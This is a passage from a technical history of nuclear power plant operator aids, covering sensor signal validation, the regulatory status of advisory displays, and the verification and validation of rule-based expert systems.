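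- When they disconnected a sensor, the program isolated it at once.

These results are good, but they do not establish a detection rate. The simulated faults exceeded the error bounds by design, so the tests give little information about smaller faults, and one natural failure is not enough to generalise from. Ray and colleagues did not publish a count of false alarms or operating hours. The reactor was also an easy case, with constant coolant flow and fuel less than 8 degrees hotter than the coolant. They warned that a commercial plant would need extra equations for its much hotter fuel.

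EPRI had already paid for a version aimed at commercial plants. *On-line power plant signal validation technique utilizing parity-space representation and analytic redundancy* (1981), by Combustion Engineering and the Draper Laboratory, covered the steam generators and feedwater of a reference plant. The technique used small models that relied on neighbouring measurements, rather than one large plant model, so that engineers could extend it piece by piece. In computer simulations, it correctly isolated various sensor failures during steady operation and transients. Its developers thought it would be extremely useful for the plant-wide disturbance analysis system that EPRI was then planning. In *Signal validation for nuclear power plants*, Deckert, Fisher and colleagues reported similar success on the same kind of subsystem with realistic sensor noise added. Neither summary gives a rate of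 missed faults or false alarms.

EPRI then turned to the safety parameter displays, several of which were having trouble supplying valid data. *Validation and integration of critical PWR signals for safety parameter display systems* describes how the designers worked from the safety functions to the variables that define them, and then to the sensors. *Validation of critical signals for the safety parameter display system*, the final report, covers 15 variables for six safety functions at the Millstone 2 and 3 plants in Connecticut. The developers tested the software off-line, on recorded plant data and simulations. Such tests can show that the calculations are right, but not how often a working control room would get a false alarm. An earlier paper, *EPRI-sponsored demonstration of signal validation at BWR and PWR nuclear stations*, discussed demonstrations at an operating boiling water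 reactor and an operating pressurized water reactor.

### Checking sensors during the diagnosis

Expert systems used further evidence to check a sensor. *Development of an expert system for signal validation* describes a University of Tennessee program that imitated how an operator judges an instrument. The program looked for a wrong average, an abnormal noise level and a wrong response to a change in the plant. Noise is useful evidence because a stuck sensor may show a plausible value that hardly fluctuates. For each anomaly, it compared the sensor with its duplicates and with a prediction of its behaviour. In a test on data from twelve steam generator sensors at a commercial plant, the program detected all three anomalies and handled cases where the two comparisons disagreed.

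The Ohio State group used the diagnosis itself to check the sensors. Chandrasekaran and Punch (1987), in *Data Validation During Diagnosis, A Step Beyond Traditional Sensor Validation*, give the example of a closed vessel that is too hot, although its pressure and cooling system both read normal. The sensors on its relief valve indicate a malfunction. In the example, only a failure of the cooling or the pressure relief can cause the heat. The evidence favours the pressure relief, but its failure should have made the pressure high. The program accepts the diagnosis and marks the normal pressure reading as questionable.

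That reasoning is sound if the list of causes is complete. If a third cause had heated the vessel without raising its pressure, the program would have treated a working sensor as suspect and kept a wrong diagnosis. Chandrasekaran and Punch had the program run extra hardware checks before rejecting the reading, and if those were inconclusive, it showed the conflict to the user.

In *An Expert System for Sensor Data Validation and Malfunction Detection*, Hashemi, Hajek and Miller (1987) tested the idea on a case that resembles Three Mile Island. In a boiling water reactor, the valves on the main steam lines close by mistake. A relief valve opens to lower the pressure and then sticks open. The position lights are wrong for both, so the control board shows the steam line valves open and the relief valve closed.

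1. On its first run the program gave its highest confidence score, 3, to a fault in the turbine control valves, which was wrong. It gave 0 to a loss of coolant and to closed steam line valves. It marked all three scores as resting on doubtful data.
2. It then checked the position of the relief valve against the temperature of the pool into which the valve discharges and the pressure in the discharge pipe. For the steam line valves it used steam flow, reactor pressure and the turbine's electrical output.
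3. It replaced the false positions and ran the diagnosis again, and this time it identified the true state of the plant.

The crew at Three Mile Island had similar indirect evidence about their own stuck valve. But the test covered only one scenario, and the developers chose both the false readings and the measurements that exposed them. Hashemi and colleagues checked a doubtful sensor only against sensors that were not under suspicion.

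### Channels that fail together

All these comparisons assume that most of the evidence is good. Ray and colleagues tested that assumption at MIT by making both temperature-difference sensors drift by the same amount. The sensors still agreed with each other, so the program rejected the model's value, the only correct one of the three. The alarm was still useful because it meant that either both sensors were wrong or the model or its inputs were. Checking the other readings showed that the sensors had drifted. Until someone checked them, a diagnostic program given the "validated" value would have used the wrong temperature difference.

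An accident can produce the same situation. Many level gauges compare the water in a vessel with a reference column of water in a pipe beside it. If steam from a broken pipe heats all the reference columns, the water in them becomes less dense and every gauge reads too high. Suppose the true level is 40 percent and three gauges read 48, 49 and 48. The gauges pass a comparison with one another because their readings differ by only one point.

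The usual defence is diversity, which the IAEA's *Advanced control systems to improve nuclear power plant reliability and efficiency* (1997) defines as having two or more different and independent ways of achieving an objective. *Signal validation in nuclear power plants using redundant measurements* describes an algorithm that cross-checks sets of sensors for different variables and addresses the case where most of the sensors for more than one variable fail at once. But sensors of different types can still be exposed to the same steam if they are in the same room. Chandrasekaran and Punch warned that common failures happen despite such precautions, especially in severe malfunctions. The MIT tests used a reactor in ordinary operation and the 1981 EPRI tests used simulation, so neither exposed real sensors to accident conditions.

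Shared sensor failures also limit how much credit a risk analysis can give an aid. Suppose that a crew misdiagnoses an event with a probability of 0.01 and that an aid fails to correct the mistake one time in ten. If the two failures are independent, the combined probability is 0.001. If there is also a 0.002 chance that bad readings mislead both the crew and the aid, the total triples to about 0.003. Improving the aid's rules cannot bring the total below 0.002.

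### A true reading that misleads

At Three Mile Island, the pressurizer really was filling with water, so additional level gauges would have given the same reading. The operators wrongly inferred from the full pressurizer that the core was covered. Signal validation would not have caught this error, because it checks only whether a reading matches the variable that the sensor measures.

A physical model might have raised an alarm, but not necessarily a helpful one. The MIT model assumed that coolant density was constant, which stops being true when water boils. Once steam formed in the reactor system at Three Mile Island, a similar model's predictions would have differed from the instrument readings, and the program would have had to determine whether the sensors or the model had failed. The mismatch would have arisen because the plant had entered a state that the model did not cover, not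 because of a fault in the gauge or the arithmetic. *Development and testing of an integrated signal validation system* calls distinguishing process changes from measurement faults the most difficult task in signal validation.

The later Ohio State program, in which Hajek and colleagues replaced a doubtful value with the one expected for the suspected fault, could have misled the crew even when its diagnosis was right. If it had used the leak symptoms from the Three Mile Island procedure, which included a low pressurizer level, it might have accepted the leak on other evidence, marked the high level reading as suspicious and replaced it with a low one. It would then have told the crew that a working gauge had failed. Hashemi and colleagues recognised the general problem, writing that when a reading conflicts with a diagnosis, the expectation may be out of date. Their example was a reactor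 recovering from a large leak, where a low water level is no longer expected.

Learning the expectations from data does not remove the difficulty. In *Comprehensive signal validation for nuclear power plants*, the computer builds a many-dimensional histogram of plant conditions during a learning phase. When a new state does not match any in the histogram, the program tests whether one or more signals are wrong. A histogram built from normal operation would be unlikely to include falling reactor pressure with a nearly full pressurizer, so the program would have started by checking for errors in signals that were correct.

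Neural networks took over much of the work of checking sensors. The IAEA's *Use of computers to enhance nuclear power plant diagnosis and operator response* (1998) lists error detection among their main uses in plants. *Large-scale signal reconstruction for sensor monitoring and diagnostics in nuclear power plants* describes combining many networks to reconstruct thousands of signals from plant data. Such networks can detect a single drifting sensor without hand-written equations. But if the training data contain no examples of boiling coolant or steam-filled containment, a network cannot reliably tell under those conditions whether the sensors have failed or the plant has changed.

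## What "advisory" and "non-safety-related" meant

A wrong diagnosis on a screen does harm only if the crew acts on it, and designers and regulators relied on this when they decided how much proof an operator aid needed. They used two labels for such aids. An aid is "advisory" if it informs or recommends but sends no command to plant equipment. It is "non-safety-related" if the plant's safety analysis does not rely on it, so the strict quality and qualification rules do not apply to it.

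A plant contains all four combinations:

| | Sends commands | Only informs |
|---|---|---|
| **Safety-related** | The system that shuts the reactor down automatically | Qualified gauges that the crew needs in an accident |
| **Non-safety-related** | The controller for the main feedwater at power | A safety parameter display |

An aid is not exempt from the strict rules just because it is advisory. A pressure gauge sends no commands, yet the rules can apply to it because the crew must be able to trust it. Some expert systems did more than advise. The 1988 IAEA meeting noted a small group of rule-based programs that controlled processes directly, while all the other applications it charted only advised people.

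### What safety-related equipment had to withstand

In the American definition, which the NRC (1997) restated when correcting several of its rules, safety-related equipment is equipment "relied upon to remain functional during and following design basis events". These events are the accidents and natural hazards that designers must show the plant can survive. Plants rely on this equipment to keep the reactor's coolant boundary intact, to shut the reactor down and keep it safe, and to limit the release of radioactivity.

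| Rule | What it demands | What could happen to an aid without it |
|---|---|---|
| Class 1E, the top class of electrical equipment | Qualified components, and power that survives the loss of the outside supply | The screen goes dark in a power failure |
| Single-failure criterion | The function survives the failure of any one component | One broken computer removes the display |
| Environmental qualification | Equipment withstands the conditions of the accident around it, such as heat and steam | A sensor fed only to the aid fails in the steam |
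| Seismic qualification | Equipment works through the design earthquake | The earthquake that breaks a pipe also stops the computer |

Environmental qualification requirements were becoming stricter during these years. According to the NRC, high industrial quality was enough before 1971. Plants licensed after that had to meet a 1971 engineering standard, and those whose safety evaluations appeared from July 1974 had to meet its successor. The NRC then began to re-evaluate the electrical equipment in every operating plant. A safety-related operator aid would have had to meet a standard that was still changing.

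Supplement 1 to NUREG-0737 required the safety parameter display system (SPDS) but exempted it from every rule in the table. The NRC's *Safety Parameter Display System (SPDS)* (1984), a section of the manual for its own reviewers, repeats the reasoning. The ordinary control room instruments already gave operators the information they needed for safe operation, and the display served only to "aid and augment" those instruments. Utilities did not need to install an earthquake-proof backup for the display, but they did have to isolate it electrically from the safety systems.

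The NRC also wrote that prompt installation of the displays could contribute a good deal to safety, and that slower work on the rest of the control room should not delay it. This is a separate argument for light treatment that does not assume the display is harmless, since an imperfect display now may prevent more accidents than a fully qualified one several years later.

The display was still required, even though it was exempt from the safety-related rules. In the letter that accompanied *Supplement 1 to NUREG-0737* (1982), the NRC asked every operating utility to propose a schedule by 15 April 1983. It explained that the supplement contained the basic requirements and that the NRC's longer guidance documents described acceptable ways to meet them.

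### When an aid needed the NRC's approval

American utilities could change a plant, or the procedures described in its safety analysis, without asking the NRC first, unless the change altered the technical specifications (the operating limits attached to the licence) or raised an "unreviewed safety question". A change raised such a question if it might make an analysed accident or malfunction more likely or more serious, might create a new kind of accident or malfunction, or reduced a safety margin on which the technical specifications were based.

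A computer that stands beside the panels and suggests the cause of a disturbance while the crew follows its paper procedures probably passes this test. The answer could change in three cases, even though the aid would still be advisory. If the utility connected the computer to the reactor protection sensors without proper isolation, a short circuit in the aid could disable a safety channel. If the computer's steps replaced the paper emergency procedures, a wrong rule might lead the crew into an error that the safety analysis never considered. And if the utility cited the aid as a reason to relax an operating limit, it would be changing the technical specifications.

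The NRC applied the same test to the SPDS. A utility that found no unreviewed question could either request a review beforehand or go ahead without one. If it went ahead, it had to send the NRC its analysis promptly after its own offsite safety committee had finished reviewing the change. NRC officials could halt the work if the display posed "a serious safety question" or the analysis was seriously inadequate. To decide this, the reviewers checked four things:

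- whether the chosen variables were adequate for judging the safety functions;
- whether the design isolated the display from the safety systems;
- whether the utility had a means of ensuring that the displayed data were valid;
- whether the utility had committed itself to a human factors programme, so that the display would not mislead the operator.

Isolation concerns what a display can do to equipment, but the other three concern what it can lead people to believe, so the NRC evidently did not accept that a display without commands was harmless. It also objected to an industry proposal to test the displays in working control rooms, because a half-finished display could mislead the crew. If such a test was unavoidable, the screen had to be marked and the whole crew told.

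The NRC's permission to continue did not mean that the display met the requirements, as the agency reminded one utility that had submitted its plans in April 1983. The reviewers also left any diagnostic functions to the utility's own control room review. A program that diagnosed faults, and could misdiagnose them, therefore received less outside scrutiny than the pressure reading next to it.

### The argument that advice can do no harm

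The case for treating advisory aids lightly can be set out in four steps:

1. The aid commands nothing, so a fault in it cannot move a valve or stop a pump.
2. The qualified instruments remain in place, and the crew knows how to work with them alone.
3. Operators check the aid's advice against those instruments before they act.
4. A crew whose aid fails is therefore no worse off than a crew that never had one, and the aid needs no qualification.

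Working groups at the IAEA meeting ruled out using an expert system in a "superior role to a human", recommended that systems built on risk-analysis knowledge be used for advice and not for control, and noted that the operator could check the system's reasoning.

Step 1 is true once the designer has isolated the aid, but it ignores what operators do in response to the aid. The relief valve lamp at Three Mile Island controlled no equipment either, but it misled the crew into leaving the valve open, and the operators themselves cut back the emergency injection.

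Step 2 wrongly assumes that operators will look at an instrument if they have it. At Davis-Besse in 1985 the acoustic monitor could have shown the operator that his relief valve was still open, but he did not consult it. An aid can also change how the crew interprets its instruments. The IAEA proceedings include a paper by Ancelin, Legaud and Gaussot on EXTRA, an expert system that Électricité de France was preparing for the Bugey 2 reactor. EXTRA diagnosed failures in the plant's electrical supplies and could show operators which sensors those failures had made unreliable. If it wrongly reported that a working gauge had lost power, the crew might well ignore that gauge.

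Some evidence supports step 3. Operators in the trial of EPRI's first disturbance analysis system checked its messages, though this used up some of the time they gained from it. Checking becomes harder as the aid takes in more data. EXTRA covered 5,024 on/off signals and 1,550 continuous measurements from the plant's computer. It could show the reasoning behind a diagnosis on request, but nobody could verify the inputs during an emergency.

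Crews also check less as they come to trust an aid. Lapinsky and colleagues found operators who trusted a display because it never raised an alarm, although its main alarms could not work while the reactor was at power. The IAEA report listed as a benefit that an operator with an accident advisor could concentrate on fewer systems, but a wrong recommendation would narrow the operator's attention just as much.

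These objections undermine step 4, because it compares a crew whose aid has gone blank with a crew that has no aid, and leaves out a crew whose working aid gives wrong advice. For example, a crew might correctly diagnose 95 percent of familiar faults and 80 percent of unfamiliar ones. The aid is right about every familiar fault and corrects half of the crew's mistakes, which lowers the error rate from 5 to 2.5 percent. For unfamiliar faults it names the wrong cause, and one in five of the crews that had the right answer gives it up, which raises the error rate from 20 to 36 percent. With these invented figures, the aid does more harm than good if more than about 14 percent of faults are unfamiliar. The real proportions are unknown, but whether crews are "no worse off" depends on how often the advice is wrong and how readily they accept it, so it does not follow from the lack of a control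 wire.

### Bainbridge's irony and the replies

In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) argued that automating an industrial process can expand the problems with its human operator instead of removing them. Designers automate the tasks they can specify and leave the operator responsible for abnormal conditions. The operator then mostly monitors, gets little practice, and has to take over when the process is hardest to control. The operator's contribution may therefore become more crucial as the control system becomes more advanced. Bainbridge also doubted that people could supervise a computer's decisions. If a computer makes the decisions because it can weigh more factors more quickly than a person, the person cannot check each one as it is made and can only judge whether it looks acceptable.

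Her main target was automatic control, and she favoured computers that supported operators with advice and better displays. A designer of operator aids could therefore claim, with only partial justification, to be following her recommendations. The IAEA's *The role of automation and humans in nuclear power plants* (1992) defines automation to include giving a machine the information processing that supports an operator's decision. A diagnostic program takes over some of the operator's thinking, much as a controller takes over some of the handling of the plant. An operator who has repeatedly watched a program find faults has had less practice at finding them alone.

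To address the problem of sudden takeover, the IAEA report, written by experts from eight countries, recommended that machines do the rigidly prescriptive work and that the operator become a "situation manager" who deals with the unexpected. Automated systems should be reliable enough that operators need not step in when they fail, and should fail gradually so that nobody has to take over an unpractised task at once. For an aid, gradual failure might mean marking a diagnosis as doubtful when its inputs start to conflict, as the Ohio State program did with its asterisk. But a program with a missing rule can be wrong without any sign of doubt. The situation manager also has to handle unforeseen events, for which people have the least practice, so the role partly solves Bainbridge's problem and partly repeats it.

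Regulators responded mainly with training and tests. The NRC treated the display's lack of Class 1E status as a reason for compensatory measures, chiefly procedures and training for when it was out of service. Crews also had to be able to recognise a failed display easily, for instance from a clock in the corner of the screen that stopped when the system did. These measures work well when an aid has stopped, but they do little when it is running and giving wrong information, because the clock keeps going.

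*Expert systems and nuclear safety*, a 1990 summary of joint work by the NRC and EPRI, addressed the difficulty more directly. It recommended tests with operators to establish that the human "retains the locus of control". One such test would give operators a wrong diagnosis from the aid in some simulator runs and count how often they reject it. The 1988 IAEA meeting asked developers to point out a system's limitations and the cases in which crews should use it with caution. Such warnings would help with known weaknesses, but an engineer who knew a rule was missing would usually add it.

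The difficulty outlasted the expert systems. *The ironies of automation... still going strong at 30?* (Baxter, Rooksby and colleagues, 2012) used case studies from three technology-dependent fields to identify where Bainbridge's ironies persisted.

### The cost of the lighter status

Safety-related equipment is defined as the equipment that the safety analysis relies on, so a utility that keeps an aid out of that class accepts that the analysis must hold without it. This makes it awkward to argue that the aid greatly improves safety, although a plant can be safe enough without an aid and safer with one. The exemption also means that nobody has had to show that the aid's computer would run after an earthquake or a power failure, or that its sensors would survive a containment full of steam. They might, and the question would matter less in an accident like Three Mile Island, where the plant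 kept its power. But in a severe accident that disables ordinary equipment, an analyst has little reason to assume that the aid still works.

A PRA can credit non-safety-related equipment, such as the main feedwater pumps, at whatever reliability its records support. NRC reviews had found that these records were poor for the SPDS.

The more useful an aid becomes, the more the crew depends on it and the more its loss matters. Supplement 1 excuses the SPDS from qualification on the ground that it only augments the other instruments, but also allows that a good SPDS "may obviate the need for large-scale control room modifications". A utility that skipped those modifications would be relying on its unqualified display, because a crew that lost it would be left with the unimproved panels.

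Full qualification would resolve this, but few aids could have justified the cost. Later American rules provide an intermediate category. In the Code of Federal Regulations, *Risk-informed categorization and treatment of structures, systems and components* has a separate class for non-safety-related equipment that performs safety-significant functions. The newer *Functional design criteria for licensing-basis events other than design-basis accidents*, also in the Code, has a similar category and requires designers to consider human actions when they decide what special treatment the equipment needs. Such a class suits a useful operator aid better than either option available in the 1980s. To put an aid there, however, a utility would need to show that the aid significantly changes what crews do, which the trials of the 1980s had seldom measured.

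## Verifying and validating a rule-based aid

American utilities could install most operator aids without first proving to the NRC that the aids' rules were correct. The crew still had to decide whether to trust the advice, and an analyst who wanted to credit an aid in a risk analysis needed to know how often its advice would be wrong. EPRI, later joined by the NRC, spent most of a decade on methods for checking such aids.

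EPRI published an early method with its contractor SAIC in *Verification and validation of expert systems for nuclear power plant applications* (1988). In that report, verification checks internal correctness by looking for errors made in turning the plan into a detailed design and then into code. Validation checks external correctness, or whether the output is right when the system runs in a realistic environment. *Evaluating Verification and Validation Methods* repeats the usual shorthand that a verified system is "built right" and a validated one is "the right system".

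Rule 1 of the earlier program for ruptured steam generator tubes infers a loss of water from falling pressure and a falling pressurizer level. If a programmer types "rising" instead of "falling", verification should catch the mistake, because the code no longer matches the plan. But even if the rule is typed correctly and passes verification, the program will miss a leak like the one at Three Mile Island, where the level rose. Only validation can find that error, and only if somebody thinks to test the program on such a leak.

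### Why rules were harder to check than ordinary code

Steam tables provide a complete specification for a program that calculates how far the coolant is from boiling, and a tester can check the program against them at any pressure and temperature. Diagnostic rule bases usually had no equivalent specification. Gilstrap (1991), in *Validation and verification of expert systems*, wrote for NASA that developers often built expert systems as a series of prototypes without requirements, and that nobody can verify or validate a system that has none. The IAEA working group liked prototyping because the expert could see and correct the program as it grew, but found that it tended to leave poor documentation. The rules then become the only full description of what the program should do, and checking them against themselves can't show that they are right.

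Rules also interact. The emergency procedure tracker at Kuosheng had about 250 rules, which form about 31,000 pairs and more than 2.5 million groups of three. A program that reads 30 yes-or-no conditions can receive about a billion combinations. The IAEA group recommended splitting a large rule base into smaller ones, testing each completely, and then testing the links. Three separate groups of ten conditions have only 3,072 combinations in total. This reduction depends on the groups being nearly independent, which is hard to arrange in a plant where most systems affect one another.

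A program's output was often tested against an expert's judgment. Preece, Talbot and Vignollet, in *Evaluation of Verification Tools for Knowledge-Based Systems*, call the person who judges the output an "oracle". If the oracle is the same expert who supplied the rules, a mistaken belief that enters the program also passes the test. The operators at Three Mile Island, acting as oracles, would have approved a rule that treated a full pressurizer as proof that the core was covered.

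Developers also kept changing the rules, which complicated testing. *The Problem of Evaluation* describes the early work on MYCIN, a medical expert system. By 1973 its developers had run perhaps a hundred cases of bacteremia (bacteria in the blood) through the program, and they revised the rules whenever a case exposed a problem. A revision that corrects one case can spoil another, so the old cases need running again after each change. But those cases are no longer independent evidence that the program works, because the developers have fitted the rules to them. MYCIN's team decided that it needed a formal experiment on randomly selected patients.

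### The joint EPRI and NRC method

In 1990 EPRI announced a joint project with the NRC in *Expert system verification and validation for nuclear power industry applications*. The main concern was certifying the knowledge base (the stored rules and facts), which EPRI expected to require new techniques. The project produced the eight-volume *Guidelines for the verification and validation of expert system software* (1995), which SAIC wrote and the NRC published as NUREG/CR-6316.

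SAIC collected 153 techniques for checking conventional software and compared them with a list of 52 types of defect. According to the summary volume of the *Guidelines*, the techniques worked well on every part of an expert system except the knowledge base. The inference engine, for example, is an ordinary program that many expert systems can share, so a thorough test of it serves all of them.

The user's manual starts with three decisions.

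| Decision | Options |
|---|---|
| How strict the checks must be | Class 1 (strictest), Class 2 or Class 3 |
| Stage of development | Requirements, design or implementation |
| Part to be tested | Whole system, knowledge base, inference engine or other reusable part, or conventional code |

The answers lead the user to one of 16 packages. Each package lists the methods to apply and their order, the qualifications the reviewers need, and the criteria for accepting, conditionally accepting or rejecting the system. SAIC also wrote detailed instructions for 11 of the methods.

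The class depends on how complex the system is and how much integrity it needs, which the EPRI edition of the manual connects to the consequences of failure. This is a better basis than the label "non-safety-related", because an advisory program that could mislead a crew in an accident can be put in a stricter class than one that schedules welding. For their volume on scenario tests, Mirsky, Hayes and Miller had considerable information about Classes 2 and 3 but were less confident in their guidance for Class 1, where mistakes would have the worst consequences.

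### Checking rules without running them

A static check examines the rules without running the program.

| Anomaly | What the checker looks for | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Contradiction | Rules that can apply together but give incompatible advice | One rule starts pump B when pump A trips; another forbids starting pump B when its oil pressure is low |
| Redundancy | A rule that another rule already covers | "If pump A trips and its breaker is open, start pump B" adds nothing to "if pump A trips, start pump B" |
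| Gap | A situation that no rule covers | No rule applies when both pumps trip |
| Circularity | A conclusion that depends on itself | "If the flow is adequate, pump B is running" and "if pump B is running, the flow is adequate" |

Preece and Shinghal treat anomalies in a rule base, such as redundant rules, as symptoms of probable errors. A redundant rule does no harm at first, but an engineer may later correct one version and forget the other.

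Consider three rules that advise a crew on emergency injection after it has started. They are an illustration, much simpler than any real procedure.

1. If the coolant is less than 30 degrees below boiling, keep injection at full flow.
2. If the pressurizer level is high, reduce injection.
3. If the coolant is at least 30 degrees below boiling and the pressurizer level is normal, reduce injection.

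The margin has two possible states and the level has three, so a checker can list every combination.

| Margin below boiling | Pressurizer level | Rules that apply | Advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 30 degrees | Low | 1 | Full flow |
| Under 30 degrees | Normal | 1 | Full flow |
| Under 30 degrees | High | 1 and 2 | Contradiction |
| 30 degrees or more | Low | None | Gap |
| 30 degrees or more | Normal | 3 | Reduce |
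| 30 degrees or more | High | 2 | Reduce |

The checker can find the contradiction only if someone has specified that "full flow" and "reduce" exclude each other. Someone must also specify which combinations can occur. An engineer in 1978 might have declared the third row impossible, reasoning that a reactor system with a full pressurizer could not be short of water, but the crew at Three Mile Island later faced that state.

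An engineer can repair the set by adding "and the coolant is at least 30 degrees below boiling" to Rule 2 and writing a fourth rule that keeps full flow when the margin is adequate but the level is low. Every row then has exactly one piece of advice. But an engineer who feared "going solid" could instead restrict Rule 1 to cases where the level is not high. That version also gives one piece of advice for every row, so it passes the same checks, even though it advises the crew to cut back injection while the coolant boils. The checker can detect the contradiction, but deciding which rule to change requires knowledge of the plant.

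Contradictions are harder to find when they involve a chain of rules. Rule 2 could be split into two rules, one concluding that the system is full when the level is high and the other reducing injection when the system is full. A checker that compares only pairs of rules would detect the conflict between Rule 1 and the second rule, but not that a high level triggers it.

Preece and colleagues describe a University of Minnesota study in which researchers planted faults in a 41-rule program. Manual testing did very well at finding them, while a checker that compared rules only in pairs did poorly. The program was small enough to test exhaustively, which favored the manual methods. In their own study, Preece and colleagues planted about 25 faults in each of three versions of a 207-rule program that monitored satellite batteries, then applied a consistency checker, a completeness checker and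 a testing tool. Each tool found faults that the others missed, which supports using several kinds of check together, although the planted faults may differ from those that engineers make by accident.

### The experiment on knowledge-base certification

The joint project tested whether such tools help people find errors in nuclear rule bases. The *Guidelines* volume on certification calls the study the first known behavioural experiment on any verification or validation activity. The experiment ran for three days with 20 participants from three nuclear utilities, the NRC's Technical Training Center, the University of Maryland, EG&G Idaho and SAIC itself.

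SAIC assigned ten people to each of two real expert systems, one that tracked emergency operating procedures for boiling water reactors and one that assessed the safety status of pressurized water reactors. The participants learned four methods and applied them in sequence. Some methods required them to group the system's requirements or trace each one to the rules that carry it out, and the others had them inspect the knowledge base directly for errors. Half the participants on each system used the best manual versions of the methods, and the other half also received results from automated tools. The four groups of five had similar experience in nuclear engineering and software.

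| | Manual methods | Methods with tool results |
|---|---|---|
| Procedure tracker | 5 people | 5 people |
| Safety status system | 5 people | 5 people |

SAIC had planted faults in both systems. According to Preece and colleagues, the experimenters used an existing tool, VERITE, and simulated the reports of a second, MetaCheck, which was only a design. SAIC concluded that people given tool results were significantly better at detecting every type of defect, raised fewer false alarms and finished sooner. MetaCheck, which used additional engineering information about each system, helped most.

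The simulated tool plausibly came out ahead because the injection example also needed facts about the plant that the rules did not contain. But a tool that exists only as a simulation has no bugs, and someone would have to write and check the engineering information for every plant. With ten people on each side, the experiment could reliably detect only a large advantage, so the benefit of the tools was probably substantial. The experiment measured how well people find planted errors in a rule base. It did not test whether the corrected program would give a crew the right advice, which the project left to scenario tests.

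### Scenario tests

A validation scenario runs the complete system through a realistic event, usually one known to be difficult. Mirsky and colleagues contacted 11 organisations and reviewed 29 documents, which gave them 39 cases of nuclear software validation. The developers had used from two to about 3,860 scenarios, mostly between 10 and 70, and no standard or regulation specified how many they needed. They also ranked the sources of scenarios by how closely each represents a real plant.

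| Rank | Source of the right answer | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Measurements from an operating plant | Mostly normal operation; instruments drift and records have gaps |
| 2 | Measurements from an experimental facility | Reduced scale and other design compromises |
| 3 | A textbook calculation | Usually too simple for a whole plant |
| 4 | Another program that the industry accepts | That program may have errors of its own |
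| 5 | Accidents that regulators require utilities to analyse | Deliberately pessimistic, so the real plant would behave differently |

After a minor change to a program, developers put regression scenarios first. They rerun these trusted cases to check that the change has not disturbed anything else, which is the appropriate defence against errors introduced by frequent edits.

They then chose scenarios for the two systems in the certification experiment. The procedure tracker, an early generic version of the one at Kuosheng, had 16. Six were events at operating plants, including the partial failure of the Browns Ferry 3 reactor to shut down, and ten were licensing accidents. The safety status system, which the NRC used in its emergency operations centre, had 26. These were eight plant events, including the 1985 event at Davis-Besse, six single malfunctions with a well-understood effect,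 and 12 licensing accidents. Three Mile Island was not among the plant events, though one of the six malfunctions was a stuck-open relief valve.

They acknowledged that there is no quantifiable way to show that a set of scenarios is adequate. Even if the 26 scenarios had been a random sample of accidents and the system had handled all of them, it could still fail in up to about 11 percent of accidents, at 95 percent confidence. Lowering that limit to 1 percent would take about 300 random scenarios without a failure. Their scenarios were deliberately challenging, so each one is more informative than a random one, but there is no sound way to turn the results into a failure rate. They also accepted that the developer could choose the scenarios, provided that somebody else had already tested the system thoroughly. A developer who has not thought of a kind of accident will probably leave it out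 of both the rules and the tests.

One proposal would have produced many more cases. A separate program would follow a path through the rules and describe each plant state and recommendation in plain words, and a specialist would flag anything unreasonable. To look for rules that are too broad, the program would find a condition that several neighbouring rules share but the chosen rule omits, and add the opposite of that condition to the chosen rule. In the injection example, Rule 3 requires a margin of at least 30 degrees and Rule 2 does not mention the margin. Adding a margin below 30 degrees to Rule 2 would show the specialist that the rule reduces injection while the coolant is close to boiling. Mirsky and colleagues expected a specialist to review dozens or even hundreds of conditions in the time that one simulator run takes, but they had neither fully designed nor tried the method.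 It would also depend on the specialist noticing that the advice was wrong.

### Whether existing methods were enough

One side of the debate held that an expert system is software and that existing methods mostly suffice. The results of the joint project gave this view good support, since conventional techniques covered everything except the knowledge base. Mirsky and colleagues argued that scenario tests apply equally to expert systems and conventional programs because they test what a system does, regardless of how it was built. Neither expert systems nor ordinary nuclear software had a rule for choosing scenarios. The IAEA working group saw "no justification for the often observed casual approach to system development" and wanted expert systems to receive the same attention to software engineering as conventional ones.

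The objection is that the knowledge base is a large exception. Mirsky and colleagues themselves wrote that it contains most of an expert system's important behaviour. Its rules can be consistent and complete but still wrong, as the injection rules were after their second repair. Scenario tests are supposed to catch such errors, but the best scenarios come from plant data, and plants seldom have serious accidents. For an accident that has never happened, testers must rely on scaled experiments, simple calculations or other programs. The two sides therefore disagreed less about which techniques to use than about how much confidence those techniques justify. Existing methods could show that a diagnostic aid was competently built, but not that its diagnoses would be right in a rare accident.

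Simulators are a partial answer. A full-scope simulator can produce accidents that no plant has had, and the IAEA group urged developers to use them for demonstrations where possible. But a simulator is another program, and a tester who relies on one is in the fourth row of the ranking. If its designers had assumed that the pressurizer level always falls during a leak, a test on it would have confirmed Rule 1 of the tube-rupture program. A simulator is most useful when its designers worked from the physics of water and steam and the rules came from operators' experience, because the two are then less likely to contain the same mistake. It is less useful for severe accidents, where the physics is uncertain.

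Limiting the aid's scope is a stronger answer. The written procedure already contains the knowledge a procedure tracker needs, so it serves as the specification that a diagnostic program lacks. *Expert systems and nuclear safety* bases verification of a tracker on the paper procedure and validation on tests with a person in the loop. A reviewer can compare each rule with a step in the procedure, and the tracker introduces no new theory of the plant. The tracker repeats any mistake in the procedure, but the crew would have faced the same mistake on paper. However, it offers no diagnosis beyond what the procedure contains, so it helps least in the unforeseen accidents for which designers most wanted expert help.

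Several of these checks need rules that a person or program can read, so they have no direct counterpart for models that learn from data. A neural network stores what it has learned as numerical weights. It has no separate rules to compare for contradictions, redundancy or loops, or to trace to requirements, and no chain of conditions for a specialist to read through. The *Guidelines* claim to cover neural networks too, and scenario tests and checks on the surrounding code do carry over, but the certification of the knowledge base does not. Yet learned models depend heavily on the cases that developers try. Cho and Lee (2026), in *Cognitive-Based State Diagnosis Module for Operator Decision Support in Nuclear Power Plants*, warn that diagnostic models may behave unpredictably outside their training data, that instrument faults can upset them, and that they may do worse on a real plant than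 on the simulator that trained them. Their design shows operators several candidate diagnoses, with confidence levels and the variables that contributed to each, and compares the diagnosis with the entry conditions of the plant's written procedures. The list of variables helps an operator judge one diagnosis, but it doesn't let a reviewer check in advance what the model will conclude for every combination of readings, as the six-row table did for the injection rules.

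## Diagnosis curves and how an aid could enter them

Scenario tests could show that an aid handled the accidents its testers tried, but a PRA needs the probability that the crew will diagnose an accident in time. In the 1980s analysts mostly estimated this from a time-reliability curve, which gives the chance of failure for each amount of time available. The available time runs from a clear sign of trouble, usually a pattern of alarms, to the last moment when a correct response would still work. To credit an operator aid with reducing risk, an analyst had to represent its effect in one of these curves.

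### The handbook before and after it covered diagnosis

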